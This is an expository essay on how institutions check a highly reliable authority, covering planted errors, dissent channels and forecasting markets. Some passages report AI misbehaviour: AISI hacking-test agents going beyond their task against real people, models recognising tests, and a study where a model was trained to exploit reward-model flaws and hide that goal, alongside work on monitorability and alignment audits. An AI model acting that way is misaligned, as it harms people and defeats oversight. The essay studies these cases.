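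One remedy is to make tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd responses from software tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. But realism can also make tests more dangerous. In a test of hacking ability, AISI gave AI agents access to the internet because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. The new controls make the tests safer, but may also make them easier for a model to recognise.

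Evaluators can instead examine ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. Developers commonly have one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. An evaluator inside the company could read the same records without warning. This works only if the records reveal what the model is doing. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

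## Planted errors that keep checkers alert and measure what they miss

An auditor who gains nothing from leniency can still overlook an error because she rarely sees one. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Planted errors*, which someone inserts on purpose to test checkers, give checkers more to find. Whoever plants the errors knows how many there are, so they can also measure what share of them the checkers miss.

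### Why checkers miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered displays, somewhat like baggage scans, for a target. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Detection can fall much further when items are very rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

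The break-even bounty, *c*/(π*d*), therefore rises faster as errors become rarer than it did in the earlier examples, which held the detection rate *d* fixed. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and the authority is wrong 0.15% of the time. A checker who caught 92% of the errors would need a bounty of about $725,000 to break even, but one who caught 27% would need about $2.5 million. Nobody has shown that people reviewing policy decisions miss errors at the same rate as people playing a luggage game, but the game suggests that reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

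Training does not stop screeners from missing more banned objects when those objects are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners looked through several sets of scans. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted when banned objects became scarce again.

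Searchers may miss targets because they give up sooner or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift towards demanding more evidence, of 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from clutter. Small studies reported the largest shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller.

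Demanding more evidence is partly rational, for the same reason the citizen's deference was. A checker who wants only to be right as often as possible should report an error only when one is more likely than not. If 1% of items contain errors, the checker needs evidence that is more than 99 times as likely when there is an error as when there is none.

A higher reward for catching rare errors should lower a checker's threshold for flagging them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Paying checkers well may therefore only partly correct their tendency to miss rare errors.

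Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, disputed that searchers missed targets because they failed to see them. They suspected that people got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it too quickly. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects and let half of them change their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
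|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People in the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools before their corrections, so they had noticed many of their own mistakes. But the remedy seems to work only for easy, fast searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which neither correcting nor confirming answers removed the effect from harder searches. Reviewing an authority's decision is slow work, so hasty keystrokes probably explain few of the errors a reviewer misses.

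Boredom may matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. These findings rely on self-reports, but they suggest some checkers need something to hold their attention as much as they need time or money.

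### Giving checkers something to find

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers tried to reduce the effect by forcing searchers to wait before answering, showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, or splitting each display in two. None of these remedies eliminated it. Having two people search the same display has had mixed results, partly because both often miss the same targets.

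Bursts of frequent targets worked better. Chen and Howe recount that Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 simulated baggage scans, 2% of which contained a threat. They mixed in ten blocks of 40 scans, with a threat in half the scans in each block, and gave feedback on people's answers only in those blocks. The miss rate on the other scans then fell to the level normal for common threats, although false alarms rose.

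Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets through the whole task instead. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The improvement did not require feedback, though feedback helped. The planted targets seem to have worked mainly by making targets appear more common.

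But planted targets helped people find only targets of the same kind. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. An institution that plants arithmetic mistakes in an authority's reports may therefore get reviewers who are better at catching them but no better at noticing a false assumption.

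Feedback on ordinary cases has the opposite effect from feedback on planted ones. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers who learned after every display whether they were right became even more inclined to answer "absent", probably because nearly every message confirmed there had been nothing to find.

Planting also takes up time that checkers could spend on real cases. Chen and Howe compared planting with the Australian practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. In their laboratory version of planting, only one person read each image, and the time saved went to reading images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Each experiment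 had only seven pairs of readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

Planting errors is expensive when the authority is right 99% of the time. A planter would have to add about 770 false decisions to 1,000 real ones to bring the share of errors to 44%. At $1,000 a check, the additional checks would cost $770,000. If they raised the detection rate from 70% to 93%, the two rates in the 2005 experiment, checkers would find 2.3 more of the ten real errors, at about $335,000 each. That makes sense only where a missed error is very costly.

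### Threat image projection

Airports plant errors on a large scale through *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the software usually does this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many planted threats must take extra training.

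Buser and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, and those who did better on the planted threats also did better in the covert tests. They estimated that a screener one standard deviation above average on planted threats would catch about 85% of the real items.

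The planted threats are useful for comparing screeners, but screeners caught a higher share of them than of real items. By the end of the study, screeners found more than 90% of the planted threats. They may have improved, or begun to recognise pictures they had seen before.

Some planted threats also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners examine 600 images containing planted threats for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). In about one in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. This raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bags distorted the rate more. Detection fell by about ten points when the researchers left out the simplest bags, and a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered one.

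The system may make screeners better at catching real threats, but this is less certain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, but governments classify much of the performance data. The system can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who suspects a bag and then learns that it contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, so they recommend keeping the covert tests.

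### Estimating the errors nobody found

It takes far fewer planted errors to measure checkers than to keep them alert. Five are enough to identify an auditor who reads nothing, which 200 back-checks could easily fail to do. That auditor will miss all five, while one who catches half of all errors has only a 3% chance of doing so.

Planted errors can also show how many real ones remain, a technique that software engineers call *error seeding*. Suppose a planter hides 40 errors in a set of decisions, and reviewers find 24 of them along with 9 real ones. They have found 60% of the planted errors. If they are equally good at finding real ones, then

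real errors ≈ 9 × 40/24 = 15,

and about 6 are still there. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and the true number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 17.

*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, needs no planted errors. Two teams search the same decisions independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, which suggests that it finds half of all errors. Since it found 10,

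real errors ≈ 12 × 10/6 = 20.

Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain.

Both estimates are too low when checkers share a blind spot. If there are 10 further errors that neither team could notice, the lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. Seeding fails in the same way unless the planter happens to include errors of that kind.

Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate far too low. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average each team finds 11 errors, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 15. The teams have found nearly 14 between them, so they would conclude that about one error remained, when about 16 did. If both teams relied on the same AI model and produced identical lists, the formula would put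 the number of remaining errors at zero.

### Finding an objective planted in an AI model

AI researchers have begun to plant errors that are closer to value errors. An *alignment audit* checks whether a model has goals its developer did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it.

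They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws. It also exploited others, although the training had never rewarded it for doing so. In effect, it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models, and further training taught it not to reveal this.

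Four teams that knew none of this had three days to investigate. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. One failure is little evidence about the value of access, but it fits the case for giving outside evaluators more access than the public has. The invented documents may also have made the objective easier to find, since one that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

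Later exercises replaced the human auditors with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that an agent working alone found the same objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the results of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside, so the advantage of internal access in the first exercise may depend on the auditor.

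The agent also found planted behaviours more easily when models had learned them from invented documents than when they had learned them from examples of the behaviour itself. A success rate on planted objectives therefore depends partly on the planting method, and may be weak evidence of how well the agent would find objectives that nobody planted.

### Planting mistakes in an AI's advice

An institution could plant mistakes in an AI system's advice to test the people who approve it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried something similar in training in an early experiment, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). The 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but they did not check everything they should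 have.

That experiment exposed people to failures before the work began. In regular use, mistakes would be planted during the work, so someone would have to remove each one before anybody acted on it, as the airport software does with the false threat. The AI system under review should not choose or write the mistakes, because it could make them easier to find than its own. If reviewers had lost the skill to recognise mistakes, planted ones would reveal the loss but not otherwise help.

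Factual errors are fairly easy to plant, because the planter can alter a correct figure and keep the original. To plant a value error, she needs a recommendation that everyone agrees is wrong, such as one that sacrifices many lives to save a trivial sum. This would catch reviewers who were not paying attention, but it would not show whether the others could recognise subtler errors, and a governing AI that is nearly always right is unlikely to make many flagrant ones.

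In the 2025 exercise, teams had to find a hidden objective, and once a team had found it, nobody disputed that it was bad. A governing AI could state its objective openly and still be wrong about whether it is worth pursuing. The test is also limited by the values of whoever plants the errors. In a society that accepted slavery, an official asked to plant a moral error might have planted a proposal to abolish it, and would have marked reviewers correct for objecting to the proposal.

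## Minority reports and protected dissent channels

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes that someone anticipated. A reviewer who notices some other mistake, or who objects to a goal that everyone else accepts, needs a way to raise it with people who can act on it. In a *minority report*, the outvoted members of a body explain their reasons alongside its decision. A *dissent channel* is a formal way for employees to take a disagreement past their own supervisors.

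A complete version of the design gives people a right to file an objection and forbids their superiors to punish them for it. It also requires someone to answer the objection on its merits, which nobody had to do for Israel's devil's advocate in 2023. The institution publishes the objection and the answer, and keeps a record of them. Over the years, people could compare that record with later events to see whose objections tend to be right.

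Most real systems lack some of these parts. In *Stifling Dissent*, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) compared dissent channels at six US agencies for the Project On Government Oversight, an independent watchdog. The table compares three of these channels with Supreme Court dissents. NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants.

| | Supreme Court | State Department | NRC | NASA |
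|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Any justice | Direct-hire staff | Staff and contractors | Direct-hire staff |
| Duty to answer | None | A reply, usually within 60 days | A panel's report and a written decision | A written decision |
| Appeal | None | None | Staff only | Up to the head of NASA |
| Publication | With the judgment | None required for 25 years | If the dissenter asks and managers agree | No central record |

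### Dissents in the courts

Supreme Court justices hold office for life, so they risk little by dissenting. Their dissents are also published, so later courts can consult them. Levine, in *why express a dissent?*, quotes Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who called a judicial dissent an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day".

Some of these appeals succeed. *Minority Will?* (England and Clark, 2025) describes two cases from 1962 and 1963 in which the court ruled against prayer and Bible reading in state schools. Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter in both, argued that the Constitution forbids religious coercion but does not let the state disadvantage religion in the name of neutrality. Lawyers took up his arguments and eventually won cases on religious displays and school funding. In a 1983 dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed that courts ask whether an abortion restriction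 imposes an "undue burden". The court adopted her test nine years later.

Famous successes are poor evidence of how often dissents succeed. England and Clark describe studies in which later majority opinions cited earlier dissents and other separate opinions favourably, but a favourable citation need not change the law. Adoption also doesn't prove that the dissenter was right. Four justices retired between O'Connor's dissent and the adoption of her test, so the court may have adopted it because its members had changed, and it abandoned the test in 2022.

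Dissents also have drawbacks. They take time to write, and they can make the law less clear, because lower courts may use them to narrow a ruling they dislike. In England and Clark's model, justices who lose the vote put effort into dissents because these may affect how lower courts apply the ruling to new facts. The majority's author, expecting this, may work harder or write a different opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia welcomed this pressure as "a sure cure for laziness" and claimed that a disproportionate share of the court's poorly reasoned decisions were unanimous.

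### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to stop leaks. A senior official, William Macomber, said at the time that dissent was very important but that "we want to keep it in the house". Messages go to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office.

Diplomats rarely use the State Department's Dissent Channel. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of their professional association, counted 75 messages in the four years of the Carter administration, about 19 a year, and 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the elder Bush, or seven a year. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach put the usual rate at five to ten a year. One diplomat, Arthur Purcell, sent several of the messages in the peak year, 1977. The journalist Kai Bird, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in the 1980s, found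 many officers who said they were afraid to use the channel.

Diplomats had some reason to fear reprisal for dissent. The State Department's rules have described freedom from reprisal as "strictly enforced", but in 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Purcell for his messages. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not penalize the ambassador, who stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s the department's inspector general confirmed that the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, had punished two subordinates for a dissent. She received a reprimand and kept her job. Diplomats who do not win promotion in time must leave the service, so a supervisor can also end a career without openly punishing anyone.

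The channel has had modest effects on policy. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2022), the head of policy planning said more than a dozen messages had arrived in the past year. Some had given leaders more confidence in changes they were already considering, and others had prompted a second look. In 2017 a security specialist, Elzar Camper, proposed giving the department's security bureau a larger role in vetting visa applicants, and the bureau's leaders used some of the recommendations in meetings with White House staff. Joseph Cassidy wrote a memo challenging the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, and heard long afterwards that it had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

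Officials can also use a reply to dispose of a dissent. The historian Hannah Gurman, as quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), concluded that the channel "does more to pacify than empower dissenters", much as the invitations to George Ball let colleagues feel they had heard the case against the Vietnam War. Secrecy makes this easier. In August 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's work on Cyprus, wrote a critique of its handling of the crisis there. The department took four months to reply, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger removed him from the post. The department released the memo more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit. More recently, ten officers won an award for a cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). One signer says in the same issue that the Secretary of State publicly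 denied the cable's existence.

In early 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a memo against President Trump's first ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they "should either get with the program or they can go". The memo showed widespread opposition, but it was not 1,000 independent checks, because people who sign a text their colleagues have written and signed may be relying on the same arguments or on one another.

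### Nuclear regulators and NASA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its procedure for *differing professional opinions* in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A panel of at least three people, if possible from outside the dissenter's chain of command, examines the objection, and the dissenter can suggest candidates for one of the seats. Once all parties agree on a summary of the issues, the panel can read internal documents and interview staff before it reports to the manager who decides. Since 2006, employees have also been able to file a *non-concurrence* against a decision that is not yet final.

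This procedure has changed decisions. In 2019 the commission clarified its rules on testing new reactor fuel after an employee appealed the rejection of his dissent. The executive director for operations thanked him and credited him with several important changes. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that such outcomes were not uncommon.

Every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had filed non-concurrences said filing had led to a worse performance rating. These were perceptions rather than proven cases, but colleagues deciding whether to speak will still hear about them. The groups surveyed were also small. From 2010 to 2018, employees filed just over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year.

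The commission overhauled both procedures in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff formally contest about ten or fewer of the thousands of decisions the commission makes each year. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions was 135 business days, which the commission did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21. Staff handling a case now work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks each objection by safety importance.

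Faster answers help a dissenter whose objection would otherwise arrive too late, and screening saves the adjudicator time. But a screener who shares the authority's view of what matters for safety may give the least attention to objections that challenge that view. There were already few cases. If the commission made 2,000 decisions a year and got 1%, or 20, wrong, ten dissents could catch at most half of the errors. Informal discussion may catch many of the rest, but it leaves no comparable record.

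Such a record lets outsiders request dissenting views without having to find the dissenters themselves. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the commission for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on its current rewriting of nuclear safety rules, together with management's replies. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, also asks what results would make the commission restore a rule it had removed.

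NASA created its dissent procedure after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position and reasons. This helps a manager see whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable. NASA usually suspends the contested decision in the meantime, which gives the dissenter a limited form of the power the promoter of the faith once had. A manager can go ahead anyway, but only by accepting responsibility for the risk.

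Dissenters at NASA can appeal up to the agency's head, and at least two have. Nobody can say how often staff use the procedure or how often the dissenters turn out to be right, because the files are scattered across the agency. A separate system for anonymous safety reports from employees and contractors received at least 808 reports in its first 33 years, or about 25 a year.

### Why a manager might want a sceptical subordinate

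In all these systems the dissenter tries to persuade someone. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models a quieter kind of dissent, in which a subordinate puts little effort into carrying out an order he dislikes or doesn't believe in. A manager who expects this has a reason to give orders that the evidence supports.

In the model, a manager chooses between two projects that are equally likely to be the right one. She has private evidence that points to the right project with probability α, but she would get more satisfaction from success with her favourite. The project succeeds only if she picks the right one and the subordinate works hard on it. He also has a favourite, which she does not know when she gives the order. He works hard if his expected satisfaction from success outweighs the effort.

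Suppose α is 0.8 and the manager values success with her favourite project 3.5 times as much as success with the other. The subordinate values success with his favourite at 1 and success with the other at 0.5. His effort reduces his payoff by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the subordinate is certain to prefer the same project as his superior, she orders that project regardless of her evidence. Her order is right half the time. He knows he can learn nothing from it, so he works hard only half the time, and the project succeeds in 25% of cases. If he is equally likely to prefer either project, she does best to follow her evidence, and her orders are right 80% of the time. Knowing this, he works hard 80% of the time on a project he likes and 40% of the time on one he dislikes, which raises the success rate to 48%. The rate would be 64% if he believed her orders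 and always liked them, so the difference is due to his lower motivation on projects he dislikes.

In general, the gain from such a mixed organisation is the product of three ratios:

2α × (gain in credibility) × (loss from mismatched preferences).

Here they are 1.6, 1.6 and 0.75, which multiply to 1.92, the ratio of 48% to 25%.

The model's case for dissent is weaker when the authority is nearly always right. With α at 0.99 and the other figures unchanged, the manager follows her evidence even when the subordinate shares her favourite. His scepticism would be needed to restrain her only if she valued success with her own favourite at least about 50 times as much as success with the other project. Landier and colleagues also find that when the status quo is very likely to be the right choice, the best organisation is one where everybody favours it. The restraint also depends on the subordinate's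 power to withhold effort, and nobody has that power over an AI system that carries out its own decisions.

In a companion study, the three economists found that companies performed better when more of their top executives had been in place before the chief executive arrived. They do not treat this as a test of the theory, because such executives might also help in other ways, for example by alerting the board to misconduct.

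### When everyone agrees

According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the court whose junior judges voted first, had to acquit a defendant whom its judges unanimously found guilty. The stated reason was that judges should wait a day before sentencing, in the hope of finding new points for the defence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that the rule also has a statistical justification.

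One of their examples is the police line-up. In experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and the researchers estimate that they would pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses in those line-ups choose him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the chance of guilt is initially 50%, one identification raises it to 79% and three unanimous identifications raise it to 94%, but with five it is 88% and with ten only 59%. Ten honest witnesses would rarely all pick out the suspect in a fair line-up, even if he were guilty, so bias becomes a likelier explanation for their agreement.

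Gunn and colleagues model the Sanhedrin as 23 judges who each vote to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, or 95% of all defendants if the trial is biased. If 1% of trials are biased and half of all defendants are guilty, the chance of guilt is 99% with 20 votes to convict, 79% with 22, and 59% with 23. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because real judges discuss a case before voting and the rate of bias is a guess.

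The same reasoning applies to citizens who are each right 70% of the time and check an authority that is right 99% of the time. Suppose that in 1% of cases a common influence, such as a misleading news report, makes each citizen 95% likely to confirm the authority's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If five citizens check and all confirm, the chance that the authority is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.06%. If 20 check and all confirm, the chance is about 0.8%, close to the original 1%. Unanimity among the 20 is then a reason to find out what they had in common, but not to reverse the authority, which is still very probably right.

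Members would soon learn to file token dissents if an institution required at least one before treating a decision as settled. A lack of filed dissents is also hard to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration's centre for evaluating drugs has over 5,000 employees. When Van Schooten and Schwellenbach asked, its ombudsman had received two differing professional opinions in nine years, and neither met the criteria for a panel review. The staff may have settled other disagreements informally, kept quiet about them, or had none.

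### Employees of AI companies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

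Some of this is now law. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide.

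These measures mainly cover danger and lawbreaking. An employee who thinks a company is training its model to pursue the wrong goal may have no protection if the training is lawful and safe. US civil servants already face this problem. When they object to a policy, they qualify as whistleblowers only if they show that its impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people", a standard that few value errors would meet.

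Employees with such objections can still go public. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter urging their companies not to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The same month, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. A resignation is persuasive partly because it requires a sacrifice, but it also removes a critic with inside knowledge from the company and ends that person's access to later developments.

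Protection makes it safer to speak, but it doesn't help when people have stopped forming their own views. Suppose an authority makes a wrong decision, 100 employees check it independently, and 70 of them see the mistake. If one in ten of those 70 dares to speak, there will be seven dissents, and protection that persuades half of the 70 to speak will raise the number to 35. If only two employees still check, even perfect protection will produce at most two dissents, too few to outweigh the record of an authority that is right 99% of the time.

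## Forecasting markets and rewards for being right against the majority

A *forecasting market*, or prediction market, can give people who have stopped checking an authority a reason to start again by letting them bet on whether it is right. They trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if it is. If a contract costs 99 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 99%. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading until the price matches her own estimate. She doesn't have to persuade a superior, and nobody has to judge her objection, as long as an outcome eventually shows who was right.

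An ordinary market breaks down when almost everybody trusts the authority. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers a case where a single person has information about an event and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. She needs someone to bet against, but a sensible stranger will suspect that she has private information and refuse. Hanson's remedy is an automated trader that always accepts bets at the current price and adjusts the price after each one. A patron covers the trader's losses, in effect paying for the information.

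### What a correction earns

Anyone may change the market's current estimate. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her new estimate minus the score of the one she replaced. In the version that Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, recommends, the score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. A trader who changes that probability from *r* to *r*′ earns

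*b* ln(*r*′/*r*),

where the patron chooses *b*, the size of the subsidy.

Suppose *b* is $1,000, the market gives the authority a 99% chance of being right, and a trader knows that the true chance is 90%. She moves the estimate to 90%. If the authority is right, she loses 1,000 × ln(0.99/0.90), or $95. If it is wrong, she gains 1,000 × ln(0.10/0.01), or $2,303. She wins only one time in ten, but her average profit is $144. With a price of *p* and a correct probability of *q*, the average profit is

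*b* [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

The expression in brackets is the *relative entropy* of the two probabilities. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart, slowly at first.

| True chance that the authority is right | Loss if it is right | Gain if it is wrong | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $95 | $2,303 | $144 |
| 95% | $41 | $1,609 | $41 |
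| 98% | $10 | $693 | $4 |

A trader who discovers that the authority is wrong twice as often as the price implies earns about $4. Unless the subsidy is large, traders earn almost nothing from small corrections to an authority that is nearly always right.

In the earlier example, a check costs $1,000 and finds half of the errors of an authority that is wrong 1% of the time. The patron must set *b* at about $41,000 to make checking profitable. Demonstrating an error then earns the trader about $188,000. This is slightly less than the $200,000 bounty in the same example because the trader also makes a small profit when a check finds nothing, by raising the price from 99% to about 99.5%.

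The market also discourages groundless objections without a separate entry fee. Traders must deposit enough to cover their possible losses. A trader who acts on a belief that the chance is 90%, when it is really 99%, loses $71 on average. The patron's bill doesn't grow with the number of traders. If one trader moves the estimate from 99% to 95% and another moves it from there to 90%, together they receive exactly what one trader would have received for the whole move.

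The patron's expected loss depends heavily on the starting price. *Evidence Markets* (2026) gives the patron's maximum loss as *b* ln *n* when the market starts with *n* equally likely outcomes, which is $693 for a yes-or-no question with *b* at $1,000. But if the authority is known to be right 99% of the time and the market starts at 50%, the first trader can move the price to 99% and collect $637 on average without adding any new information. Starting at 99% cuts the patron's expected loss to at most $56.

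*LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets *b* as what the patron pays per unit of information, so she should set it according to how important the question is. Everyone can read the market price for free, so she is buying a public good. In the earlier example of a million people who together lose an average of $10,000 per decision, catching half of the errors would be worth $5,000 per decision and cost a public patron about $1,000.

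### Why prices cannot hold all the information

Unless someone subsidizes the market, informed traders can profit only at the expense of other traders, and only while the price is wrong. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this leads to a paradox. If prices already contained all available information, nobody would pay to gather any, because they could just read the price. But if nobody gathered information, prices would contain none and someone could profit by gathering it, so neither situation can last.

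Their way out is a market in which prices are always somewhat wrong. Random changes in the supply of an asset keep outsiders from working out exactly what informed traders know, so people who pay for information can recover its cost. In their worked model, the share of the purchasable information that is missing from the price is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*,

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* compares the uncertainty that the information would remove with the uncertainty that would remain.

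When people can already read the judgment of a very good authority, there is little left to learn, so *n* is small. Suppose the top of the fraction is 0.02. The price fails to reflect 2% of the information when *n* is 1, and 20% when *n* is 0.1. When *n* is 0.02 or less, nobody buys information. An unsubsidised market will therefore leave a larger share of a better authority's remaining errors uncorrected.

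Cheaper information helps a market reach the right price, though not for every kind of bet. Suppose two inspectors each know whether one of two claims is true, and the authority is wrong if exactly one claim is true. If each claim is as likely to be true as false, each inspector still puts the chance of an error at 50%. Neither has a reason to move a price of 50%, although together they know the answer. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) studies a market like Hanson's in which traders can buy more information. It proves that once information is cheap enough, a contract that pays a different amount in every possible situation always ends up at the right price. Even a slight fall in cost can make a market work, whereas an opinion poll improves only gradually.

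However cheap information is, a contract may still fail if it pays one amount in two situations and a higher amount in two others. A simple bet on whether the authority is right fits this description if the authority can be right in at least two ways and wrong in at least two ways. Galanis and Mikhalishchev also cite laboratory experiments in which traders bought too much information and prices still did not reflect all of it.

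### Paying people to be right when most are wrong

A checker who examines the same evidence as everyone else adds little, even if she is usually right. In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2016) ask which rewards would lead people to examine different evidence. In their model, a yes-or-no outcome depends on up to 10,000 independent factors of varying importance. Each voter observes one factor and votes for the outcome it indicates, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Voters who earn small rewards copy those who earn larger ones, so attention shifts towards the factors that are rewarded most.

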